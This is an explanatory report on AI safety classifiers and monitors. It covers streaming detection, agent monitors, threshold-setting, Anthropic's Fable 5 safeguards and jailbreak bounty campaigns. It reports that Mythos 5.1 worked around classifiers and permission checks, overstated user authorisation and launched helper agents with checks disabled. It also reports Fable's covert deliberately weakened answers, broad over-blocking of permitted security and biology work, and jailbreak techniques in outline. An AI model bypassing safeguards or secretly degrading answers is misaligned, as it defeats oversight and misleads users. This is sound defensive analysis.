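Kavumba and colleagues also report an F1 score of 97.5 for StreamGuard on this test. But every answer in the test was unsafe, so false positives were impossible and the score only restates the recall of 95.1%. A separate test measured false positives on harmless answers that look dangerous. StreamGuard wrongly flagged 4.5% of them and Qwen3Guard-Stream 4.6%, so StreamGuard's better detection did not come from flagging more answers overall. The result was less clear for smaller models, where the 3-billion-parameter StreamGuard wrongly flagged 6.0% and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream 4.9%.

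The timing test provides little evidence about answers that start out harmless, because the marked sentence was the first one in 91% of cases. Even when detection is on time, a service that displays each token immediately may already have shown the user most of the harmful sentence. Forecasting can also stop an answer that would have ended harmlessly, such as "The murderer is for you to discover".

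### Holding back one sentence at a time

A service can avoid showing unchecked text by delaying it slightly. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects the model's output in a buffer until a sentence is complete. A classifier with 4 billion parameters then checks the answer so far while the model writes the next sentence. The user sees each sentence only after it passes.

The classifier adds little delay if it checks text faster than the model writes it. Yu and colleagues ran a simulation with answers averaging 160 tokens in 16 chunks, where each check took 36 milliseconds on average. At 160 tokens per second, the model needs 62.5 milliseconds to write a ten-token chunk, so each check finishes before the next chunk is ready and only the last check adds a delay, of 36 milliseconds. Stopping the model during every check would add 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds. At 320 tokens per second,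 the model gets ahead of the classifier and the added delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds. The user must also wait for the model to finish the first sentence, which takes half a second for ten tokens at 20 tokens per second.

Checking whole sentences instead of single tokens also gives the classifier fewer chances to make a mistake. If each check had a 0.5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless answer, and the errors were independent, 16 checks would flag about 8% of harmless answers, while checking each of 160 tokens would flag about 55%. Errors on neighbouring tokens are far from independent, so the difference is smaller in practice. But false flags still accumulate over repeated checks, which is why Anthropic averages its probe's scores and StreamGuard must give two unsafe verdicts in a row before an answer counts as unsafe.

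Across five test sets, SentGuard flagged an average of 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones. The false positive rate ranged from about 4.5% on WildGuardTest to 15.2% on Safe-RLHF. These sets contain many sensitive questions, so this rate would probably be lower on everyday traffic, but an operator would have to measure that before using the classifier.

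SentGuard detects harm early in large part because it was trained on unfinished answers. Yu and colleagues cut conversations off at different sentences and labelled each fragment according to the evidence it contained. On WildGuardTest, a version trained only on complete answers caught 61.3% of unsafe answers within two sentences. Adding the fragments to the training data raised this to 88.7%. Early detection also saves computing power, because the protected model can stop writing. On average, SentGuard needed between 5% and 27% of an unsafe answer to classify it, depending on the test set.

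### Choosing which layers to read

Anthropic's probe reads every layer of the protected model and uses the same weights at every token. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more flexible way to read activations. For each token, a small network selects the four layers that seem most useful given the text so far. A second network combines their activations and updates a running estimate of risk at each token. The added networks have about 15.6 million parameters, and the protected model does not change.

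ADTGuard also estimates where the harm begins in each training example. In the first round of training, every token of a harmful answer has a target of 1. In later rounds, the targets depend partly on how the classifier's own scores rose in the previous round. Suppose its scores for four tokens were 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.8. The total rise is 0.8, and the share of that rise reached at each token is 0, 0.125, 0.875 and 1. If c_t is this share, the new target is

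q_t = β + (1 − β) · c_t

The weight β falls from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0 over five rounds. With β = 0.5, the targets in the example are 0.5, 0.56, 0.94 and 1. With β = 0, the first token has a target of 0, which is correct if the answer begins harmlessly. The method doesn't need StreamGuard's continuations, which take a lot of compute, or SentGuard's labelled fragments. But it relies on the classifier's early predictions, so it could reinforce a mistake about where the harm starts.

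The main measure in this study, streaming F1, counts an answer as flagged if any part of it triggers the classifier. Of the three methods compared that read activations, ADTGuard scored best in 14 of 15 combinations of protected model and test set. Neither of the other two was a linear probe trained with Anthropic's weighted loss, so the results don't show whether choosing layers works better than reading all of them.

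ADTGuard's experiments suggest that the choice of layers matters less than the training targets. Adding layer selection to a simple network of similar size raised streaming F1 only from 86.05 to 86.09. Combining information across layers and tokens raised it to 87.51, and refined targets raised it to 93.58. In an experiment on the finished design, keeping a target of 1 for every token of a harmful answer led to 137 false positives and 10 missed harmful answers. Refined targets reduced false positives to 38 but increased missed harmful answers to 31.

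ADTGuard had a higher streaming F1 than any of the separate classifiers that read text on four of five test sets. Its lead over SentGuard depends on how each classifier was run. On two sets, SentGuard had to check every ten tokens instead of at the end of each sentence, and ADTGuard led by about 11 points. On the other three, SentGuard checked sentences as its designers intended, and the two were within two points of each other, with SentGuard ahead on one set.

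ADTGuard adds 2.33 milliseconds per token when it guards a model with 8 billion parameters. A request with a 1,000-token prompt and a 1,024-token answer took 21.71 seconds instead of 19.32, an increase of 12.4%. Some services can accept this delay, but a linear probe adds almost none.

### OpenAI's staged monitors

OpenAI began reading its models' activations to check answers during generation in July 2026. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes activation classifiers for Sol and Terra, the two more capable models in the GPT-5.6 family. When the classifiers detect signs that harmful content may be coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content. If the check confirms the harm, the system blocks the answer. Otherwise the text resumes, so a false positive from the classifiers causes only a pause. OpenAI uses this system for higher-risk cases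 and has to train the classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

All conversations also go through a two-tier check like the one for GPT-5, and the check now covers cybersecurity as well as biology and chemistry. On Sol and Terra, the first tier combines classifiers that read text with classifiers that read activations. If any classifier flags a conversation, it goes to the second tier, a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard.

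Cunningham and colleagues point out that the first stage of OpenAI's two-tier check detects sensitive topics, while the first stage of their own detects jailbreak attempts. The choice affects which exchanges reach the second stage, which uses more compute. A topic classifier should escalate a biology student's homework along with a request for help with a pathogen, so the compute needed depends on how many users ask about biology. A classifier trained to detect harm can let the homework pass, but harm is harder to identify than topic.

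OpenAI measured the recall of the whole two-tier system on difficult examples that experts had checked.

| Domain | Check of the prompt | Check of the answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

If "overall" means that at least one of the two checks flagged the exchange, the checks often miss the same cases. If their misses were independent, overall recall would be higher, at 98.7% for biology and 94.9% for cybersecurity. In cybersecurity, checking the prompt as well as the answer raised recall by less than one percentage point, though a prompt check can still save computing power by stopping a request before the model answers. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, so the figures don't describe ordinary traffic. Recall also doesn't measure how many harmless requests the system blocks.

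OpenAI kept both systems for GPT-6 Astra and added a monitor for AI agents that exceed their users' instructions. The monitor reviews the agent's chain of thought, its actions and the conversation for signs of this, such as unauthorised transfers of sensitive data. The agent does not wait for the monitor's approval before acting, but the monitor can pause or end a conversation after detecting a serious problem. OpenAI acknowledges that the agent may do harm before the monitor intervenes. Stopping the agent at that point would not recover a file it had already sent, whereas a service can hold back harmful text until a check is complete.

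What the monitor can do also depends on how customers connect to the model. When it pauses an action in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before the agent continues. In the API for outside developers, the task stops instead. Some API requests include nothing that links them to earlier ones, so the monitor can check each request but can't reconstruct the whole task or pause it automatically.

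*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI also monitors its models during training and testing. Activation classifiers check every token and escalate possible problems to a series of increasingly powerful automated investigators. These examine the model's actions and available reasoning for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false positive.

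This monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the model activity it covers, compared with about 1% for Anthropic's classifiers. But Anthropic's classifiers check for help with a few kinds of weapons, while OpenAI's investigators may have to follow a long series of actions by an agent. Most of the 20% probably goes to the investigators, since classifiers that read activations can need very little compute.

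## Setting the threshold and handling a flagged answer

The operator of a safety classifier must choose a threshold and decide what happens to the answer and the user after a flag. Both choices mainly affect people who have done nothing wrong, because nearly all traffic, and nearly everything a classifier flags, is harmless.

### Why most flags are false

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, 100 of which are harmful, and its classifier catches 95 of them. The share of correct flags then depends on how many exchanges the classifier flags in total.

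| Share of exchanges flagged | Flags | Harmful exchanges caught | Harmless exchanges flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 38,000 | 95 | 37,905 | 0.25% |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 95 | 4,905 | 1.9% |
| 0.0019% | 190 | 95 | 95 | 50% |

The number of harmful exchanges in the table is invented, but the first two rates come from Anthropic's two generations of Constitutional Classifiers. The first, by Sharma and colleagues, raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The second, by Cunningham and colleagues, would have refused 0.05% of the traffic it scored in its shadow deployment. On the table's assumptions, the newer system wrongly flags 33,000 fewer harmless exchanges, but about 98% of its flags are still wrong. For half its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only one harmless exchange in about 105,000.

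When harm is rarer in real use than in the training data, developers also can't read a classifier's score as the chance that a real user is asking for something dangerous. A classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples may give an exchange a score of 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1. Those odds hold only where half of the exchanges are harmful. If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, the odds become 99 to 99,999, a probability of about 0.1%.

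### Weighing the two errors

An operator can still have good reason to act on a probability that low. If a missed harmful answer is M times as bad as a needless block, blocking makes sense when the true probability of harm, p, satisfies

p · M > 1 − p, or p > 1/(1 + M)

With M = 10,000, the operator should block any exchange with more than about a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful. For the classifier in the example, that probability corresponds to a score of about 0.91.

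An operator thinking of lowering the threshold should compare the extra harmful exchanges caught with the extra needless blocks, because the averages in the table can mislead. Suppose this raises the number of flags from 5,000 to 38,000 and the number of harmful exchanges caught from 95 to 98. If catching one harmful exchange is worth 10,000 needless blocks, the three extra catches are worth 30,000, but they add 32,997. The operator should therefore leave the threshold where it is, even though the system as a whole would still look worthwhile at the lower threshold, since 98 × 10,000 is far more than the total of 37,902 needless blocks.

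Nobody knows the right value of M for help with a biological weapon or can count the harmful exchanges that a classifier misses in real traffic. So developers usually set a limit on refusals of ordinary conversations, as Sharma and colleagues did, and choose the best threshold within that limit.

The limit on false flags has to specify whether it applies per exchange or per session, because false flags add up over a long session. If each exchange has a 0.1% chance of a false flag and the flags are independent, about 5% of sessions with 50 exchanges will contain at least one. A rate of 5% of sessions may therefore be much closer to 0.05% of exchanges than it looks.

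### What the system does after a flag

The simplest way to handle a flagged answer is to replace it with a refusal message. This withholds the whole answer, but a harmless user gets no help, and an attacker learns that one wording failed and can try another. A classifier that acts during generation stops the answer partway, which may leave a user with half an explanation or an AI agent with a half-rewritten program.

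Agents sometimes try to get around a safeguard that blocks them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude 5.1 models reports rare cases in which Mythos 5.1, the version for vetted customers, worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task, sometimes overstating what the user had authorised. These cases, and a few in which the model started helper agents with permission checks disabled, made up less than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored.

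Falling back to a less capable model, rather than refusing, makes a false positive less bad for the user. If the weaker model's answer is only a tenth as bad for a harmless user as a refusal, then by the formula above, the operator can act at a probability of harm about ten times lower. The protection depends on the weaker model lacking the dangerous skill or refusing to use it, and it weakens if the company replaces the fallback model with a stronger one.

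Human review can settle doubtful cases, but not at the volume of raw flags. At five minutes each, 5,000 flags take about 417 hours to review and 38,000 take about 3,167, though in the example both sets contain the same 95 harmful exchanges. Reviewers do better if software first groups flags by user. With a false-flag rate of 0.05%, a harmless user with 200 exchanges in a month has a 9.5% chance of at least one false flag, but only about a 0.015% chance of three or more. This calculation assumes that false flags are independent, which isn't true for a virologist whose ordinary work may trigger the classifier every day.

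Review depends on storing conversations, which some business customers object to. When Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule, it promised to log every time staff accessed the data and not to train models on it. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 'sets a new standard for coding'* describes a different arrangement that Anthropic announced later, in which the data stays in cloud storage that the customer controls.

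Verified access relaxes the safeguards for people whose identity and employer the AI company has checked. The check is useful because a penetration tester, whom a business pays to break into its own systems, sends much the same requests as a criminal hacker. Anyone can claim to be a tester, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it could not verify somewhat more readily than the earlier Claude Opus 5 did. A check outside the conversation is harder to fake, although a criminal could still steal a verified account.

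### Claude Fable 5 and its safety margin

Anthropic used nearly all of these responses for Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. The same model also went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies as Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Fable's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead and the user saw a notice.

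According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic deliberately set the threshold so that its classifiers acted on some requests it knew were probably harmless. The company called this range of requests a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose a dangerous request would normally score 0.9, and a jailbreak lowers its score to 0.6. The request would get past a threshold of 0.7 but not one of 0.4. At the 0.4 threshold, a jailbreak that lowers scores by 0.3 works only on requests that originally scored below 0.7, most of which are harmless or nearly so.

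According to Anthropic, the safeguards acted in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average included both people who never mentioned a sensitive subject and people who worked on one all day, and the second group soon complained. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, who wrote that Fable rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even reading a blog post. Security specialist Matt Suiche found that a request to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable passed routine incident response and basic forensics work to the weaker model.

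Anthropic had conceded at launch that the safeguards were stricter than ideal, but argued that a wide margin let everyone else use the model sooner. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, supports this reasoning. It argues that Anthropic would not have released the model to the public without safeguards, so the practical alternative to getting Opus 5% of the time was getting it all of the time. This argument works well for a novelist or an accountant, but poorly for an incident responder, who got Opus for much of the working day anyway. It also ignores the option of switching to another company. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, said that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

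### Hidden safeguards made visible

A fourth safeguard covered requests to help develop frontier language models, for example by building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips. In the system card passage quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic justified this safeguard by the ability of recent models to speed up their own development. Fable gave a deliberately less effective answer to these requests without telling the user, rather than refusing them or passing them to Opus. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

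Researchers found the passage in the 319-page document within hours of the launch. Goldman (2026) reported their objections in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to a research tool in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the "secret sabotage" supported the view that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, argued that the policy was unsafe by its own standards, since Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else.

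Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, another of Willison's posts, reproduces the company's explanation. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can have a narrower target, which allowed Anthropic to release the model quickly with very few false positives. The company called this "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and said that flagged requests would now fall back openly to Opus 4.8. Developers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal.

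The technical argument for secrecy is sound. An attacker who sees every block can rephrase a request until one version passes, so the classifier has to cover the rephrasings too, and it catches more harmless requests along with them. But secrecy also removes the main way to find mistakes. Users can complain about a visible fallback, but if they unknowingly get a worse answer, they may conclude that the model is bad at the task or build on the flawed answer. The claim of very few false positives therefore rested on Anthropic's own measurements. Anthropic warned that making the fallback visible might lead to more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred the company to drop this category of refusals altogether.

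### The Amazon report and the suspension

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned that Amazon researchers had reported a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

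Anthropic then tested whether other models could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had only got past blocks in the safety margin, where the classifiers block routine defensive work as a precaution.

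The company nevertheless trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in the report. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The new classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

The 99% figure applies to one technique that the developers knew about when they trained the classifier, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier handles variations. The gain in safety also looks small if Anthropic's comparison is right, because flagged requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. Programmers, however, are interrupted more often. Anthropic made the comparison about its own product, which was under suspicion, although it reports that researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both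 the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong.

### Four categories of cyber use

Part of the dispute arose because outsiders did not know what the classifiers were supposed to block. After Fable's return, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreak severity and a list that divides cybersecurity work into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
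| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, malware development, removal of stolen data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known, legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as part of the safety margin |
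| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, incident response, analysing malware | Allow, and count any block as a probable false positive |

The categories depend on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a skill, not on whether it has legitimate uses. For instance, Anthropic prohibits help with evading security software because attackers gain far more from it, even though defenders regularly practise it. Security professionals do high-risk work as a normal part of their job, and it differs from criminal work mainly in who does it and with whose permission.

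Under these definitions, secure coding and incident response are benign uses, so the blocks that Suiche and Lee complained about in June were errors by Anthropic's own standard. Palmiotti's complaint is partly different, because a team that attacks systems for a living does much of its work in the high-risk category, where Anthropic intended the blocks. Anthropic's solution for such teams is verified access rather than a better classifier. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* sets out plans to expand the Cyber Verification Program for this purpose.

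The boundary between the two middle categories moves as other companies' models improve. Finding a certain kind of vulnerability is high-risk while only Fable can do it, and becomes low-risk once other widely available models can. Anthropic therefore has to keep testing its competitors' models to know where to set its threshold, and a classifier trained in June may be too strict by December.

### Biology after the August rewrite

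Biologists lost more access than security staff did. Anthropic had promoted the launch with examples of drug design and genomics research by Mythos 5, but it released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Someone who asked about a blood test or a school assignment could also get an answer from Opus instead.

Anthropic answered that harmful and beneficial biology are often the same work. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. Someone who wants a weapon can present the task as such research. Anthropic's alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months until it had a more precise classifier.

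The company released that classifier on 7 August, after rewriting the rules behind it. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable now answers most everyday questions about health and education and helps clinicians with more of their work. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Fable still does not answer requests about virology, toxicology or molecular design. These requests go to Opus 5, which had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback for biology. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes Fable unsuitable for professional biology research. It offers those researchers a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved users models with more permissive safeguards.

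Fallbacks can fall whether or not the classifier misses more harmful requests. Suppose the old classifier produced 1,000 fallbacks, ten of them for harmful requests. A better classifier might release 850 harmless requests and keep all ten harmful ones. Raising the old classifier's threshold instead might release 845 harmless requests and five harmful ones. Both changes reduce fallbacks by 85%, but the second lets half of the harmful requests through. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally acts on harmful and dual-use research, which suggests the first kind of change, but it gave no miss rate for either.

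### Versions 5.1 and 5.2

Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September, changed the cybersecurity safeguards but kept the biology ones. ITPro reported 60% fewer false positives, while Axios reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. These are different quantities, because interventions include correct blocks. If 70 of 100 interventions had been false positives, removing 60% of the false positives would leave 58 interventions. Reducing all interventions by 60% while keeping every correct block would leave 40, and would remove 86% of the false positives.

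Some of the improvement came from a change in policy. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which its owners usually have, but not in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work from. Some requests that were correctly blocked under the old policy are therefore now permitted. Anthropic also widened the safety margin because the new model is better at attacking software. False positives can still fall with a wider margin if the classifier separates harmless from harmful requests more accurately, or if the rules forbid less.

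To measure false positives, Anthropic took cybersecurity sessions from users of Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5. Using Opus traffic was sensible because many security professionals had probably stopped bringing such work to Fable 5, so its own traffic would have contained too little of the work it used to block.

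Anthropic also published a result on missed harm for cybersecurity, which it did not do for biology. Fable 5.1's classifiers scored perfectly on a set of harmful examples from the prohibited and high-risk categories, so the reduction in false positives did not come from letting this kind of request through. The perfect score also means that the set is too easy to reveal any remaining weakness.

Anthropic drew the examples for a separate test of vulnerability finding from traffic that its monitoring probes had picked out. If the probes miss some kind of request, the test won't include it and so can't show whether the classifiers miss it too.

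Anthropic released version 5.2 on 9 November, again split into a guarded Fable and a less restricted Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards for the general public, and expanded verification programmes through which organisations in both fields can apply for Mythos. Verified access has grown from a small partnership at the June launch into a regular route for professionals, whose work a classifier cannot reliably distinguish from misuse by the text alone.

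### What a benchmark of a guarded model measures

Fallbacks also make models harder to compare. Digital Applied (2026) notes that Anthropic left Fable 5 out of its results on ProgramBench, a programming test, because reconstructing a compiled program sets off the cybersecurity classifiers. It adds that, at launch, the API returned a refusal category by default, whereas Anthropic's own apps passed flagged requests to Opus 4.8.

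The same model can therefore get two different scores. Suppose a test has 100 equally difficult tasks, Mythos solves 80% of them and Opus 60%, and ten tasks trigger the classifiers. A tester who uses the app, where Opus answers the flagged tasks, would measure 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 60 = 78% for Fable. A tester who uses the API without a fallback would measure 0.9 × 80 = 72%. Both scores reflect what some customers get, but they are lower than the underlying model's 80%.

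Anthropic deals with this by reporting the two configurations separately and stating which one it tested. For cybersecurity, it tests Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off to find out how dangerous the model would be without them. It gives no separate scores for Fable 5.1 because, it says, the classifiers acted consistently across all of its cybersecurity tests, so Fable's performance is nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. But a user with a working jailbreak would get answers from the stronger model.

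## Testing a guarded system

A guarded system is stronger the more skill, time and money it takes to find a working jailbreak. Testing shows which attacks failed and how hard people tried, but it can't prove that no jailbreak exists.

### How testers measure robustness

The test that takes the least work is a fixed set of attack prompts, which testers send to every system they want to compare. Such sets become less useful as models improve. A benchmark catalogue at Stanford lists *HarmBench*, a collection of 400 harmful requests, as saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes good systems from better ones. Two *HarmBench* scores may also come from different versions of the test. The original applies 16 attack methods to the requests, while Stanford's safety leaderboard sends them unaltered.

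An average success rate over a fixed set of attacks can hide a universal jailbreak. For example, a test set might have 100 styles of attack with 100 prompts in each style, and 4% of the prompts might succeed. That could mean that every style works on 4 of its 100 prompts, or that four styles work on every prompt and the rest never work. An attacker would much prefer the second system, even though both have the same score.

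In paid red teaming, people attack the system and change their approach when an attack fails. Anthropic gives participants a list of forbidden questions and offers a bounty that grows with the number of those questions a jailbreak gets the system to answer.

Testers then have to decide whether an answer contains enough detail to count as harmful. Cunningham and colleagues first have a model without safeguards answer each forbidden question. Language models turn those answers into a rubric that lists the key pieces of information, then check how many the attacker's answer contains. The attack succeeds on a question if its answer scores at least half as high as the unguarded model's. If the unguarded model covers 16 of 20 points, the attacker needs eight. This rule filters out vague answers, which a simple check for refusals would count as harmful. But an answer that covers eight points may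 still omit the one step a novice would get wrong, and an expert may need only three points.

Campaigns also differ in size, and more attempts usually turn up more jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues therefore report the number of high-risk vulnerabilities that participants found per thousand queries. They count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeds on more than five of eight questions.

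### The 2025 tests of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic first invited outsiders to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it. Anthropic counted people as active if they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. The company offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one.

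The prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much compute to be a practical product. Its result is therefore weak evidence of how well a classifier would work at a threshold that ordinary users would tolerate.

Anthropic tested a more practical version automatically, with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. Adding classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The set of prompts was fixed, so it isn't possible to tell from the 4.4% whether one style of attack worked reliably.

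In the public challenge in February 2025, participants had a week to get through eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 people who passed at least one level. Together they held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours. Four people passed all eight levels, all in the last two days, and one of them used a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total. The successful methods included known types of attack such as encoded text, role play and replacing dangerous words with harmless ones.

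Participants found a universal jailbreak in the practical version after roughly as much effort as had been spent on the prototype without finding one. This doesn't establish that the prototype was stronger, because the questions and participants differed, and a difference of one jailbreak could be luck.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in a real service it could investigate users who kept triggering them and retrain the classifiers on what it found. However, participants had only a week, while a real attacker may have months.

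The grader was a version of Claude, and its safety training led it to refuse to grade about 1% of submissions, including 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic later estimated that regrading would have changed 0.26% of all results. Most users who got a refusal ran the grader again.

### Four systems and 21 serious finds

For their 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues used bounty programmes to test four designs, from the original pair of separate classifiers to the final combination of a probe and a classifier. The intervals in the table are calculated from the paper's counts.

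| System | High-risk finds | Queries | Finds per thousand queries | 95% interval | Finds that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.001 to 0.032 | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 | 0 |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 | 0 |

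The paper describes the last system as the most robust of the four. Its rate is the lowest, about a quarter of the first system's, but that rate is based on a single find.

Rare, independent events follow a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of seeing k events when the expected number is μ equals e^(−μ) · μ^k / k!. A 95% interval contains every μ that would not make the observed count surprisingly high or low. With one find, the lower limit is the μ at which one or more finds would have a probability of only 2.5%:

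1 − e^(−μ) = 0.025, so μ ≈ 0.025

The upper limit is the μ at which no more than one find would have that probability:

e^(−μ) · (1 + μ) = 0.025, so μ ≈ 5.57

Dividing both limits by 198 gives 0.0001 to 0.028 finds per thousand queries. For 13 finds, the limits are 6.9 and 22.2, and dividing them by 695 gives 0.010 to 0.032. The two intervals mostly overlap.

Two systems can differ even when their intervals overlap, so a direct comparison is useful. The two systems had 14 finds between them, and the newer one received 22% of the queries. If both were equally hard to break, the newer system would have about three of the 14 finds on average, and would have one or none by chance about 15% of the time. The data therefore favour the newer system, but only weakly. The absence of universal jailbreaks in the newer system is even weaker evidence. At the first system's rate of four in 695,000 queries,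 198,000 queries would produce only 1.1 on average, and none about a third of the time.

The calculation assumes that the jailbreaks were found independently and that the campaigns were alike. One skilled person can submit several related jailbreaks, which makes the uncertainty larger than calculated. Queries are also an uneven measure of effort. Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the last system and sent an average of one query every 32 seconds, so many queries were probably small variations on the one before. Thousands of near-copies lower the number of jailbreaks found per query without making the system any safer.

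Some changes between campaigns made the later systems look worse than they were. For the cascade and the final system, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, paid extra for especially detailed answers, and gave participants sample questions with their rubrics. It also replaced four of the eight questions, which could have made the task easier or harder. The protected model changed too, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, though the researchers doubt this mattered much for the first comparison.

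The time needed to find vulnerabilities doesn't establish which system is hardest to break. The four universal jailbreaks of the first system took an average of 27 hours by the participants' estimates, and the one for the exchange classifier took 100 hours. High-risk vulnerabilities in the cascade took an average of 33 hours to find, and the only one in the final system took 30.

No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but a footnote in the paper reports that expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Finding no universal jailbreak in 569,000 bounty-programme queries therefore doesn't show that none exists. The paper doesn't say whether such experts also attacked the final system.

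A system can become more robust by refusing more requests, so the comparison should include refusal rates. On real traffic, the four systems refused 0.073%, 0.038%, 0.036% and 0.050% of requests, in the order of the table. The final system refused slightly more than the two before it. The original 2025 system's rate was 0.38%. Most of the reduction from that rate doesn't depend on the exchange classifier or the probe, because the first system in the table, Anthropic's newer version of the same two-classifier design, refused 0.073% without them.

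Cunningham and colleagues also found that bugs in the surrounding software could act as jailbreaks. A classifier gives no protection if a fault stops it from receiving part of the text, which is a reason to test the finished service as well as its models.

### Published attacks on a whole pipeline

Most academic papers on jailbreaks test the protected model alone. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) also filtered the model's input and output. They tried ten published kinds of attack on seven models, using six filters and 417 harmful requests. They matched each request with a harmless one on the same topic. An attack counted as a success only if it passed the filter at both input and output and the final answer was harmful.

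At least one filter detected nearly every kind of attack. For instance, an attack that rewrites its prompt after each failure got harmful answers from the unguarded Mistral 7B on 98% of requests. Llama Guard missed 8% of these attacks when it checked the prompts and answers, and OpenAI's o3 missed 1%. Many published attacks make the prompt look strange or openly malicious, which doesn't matter in a test of the model alone but makes the attack easy for a filter to detect.

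However, "at least one filter" is an easy standard to meet, because one of the six, Meta's PromptGuard, flagged everything. The table shows how the filters did on requests without a jailbreak.

| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
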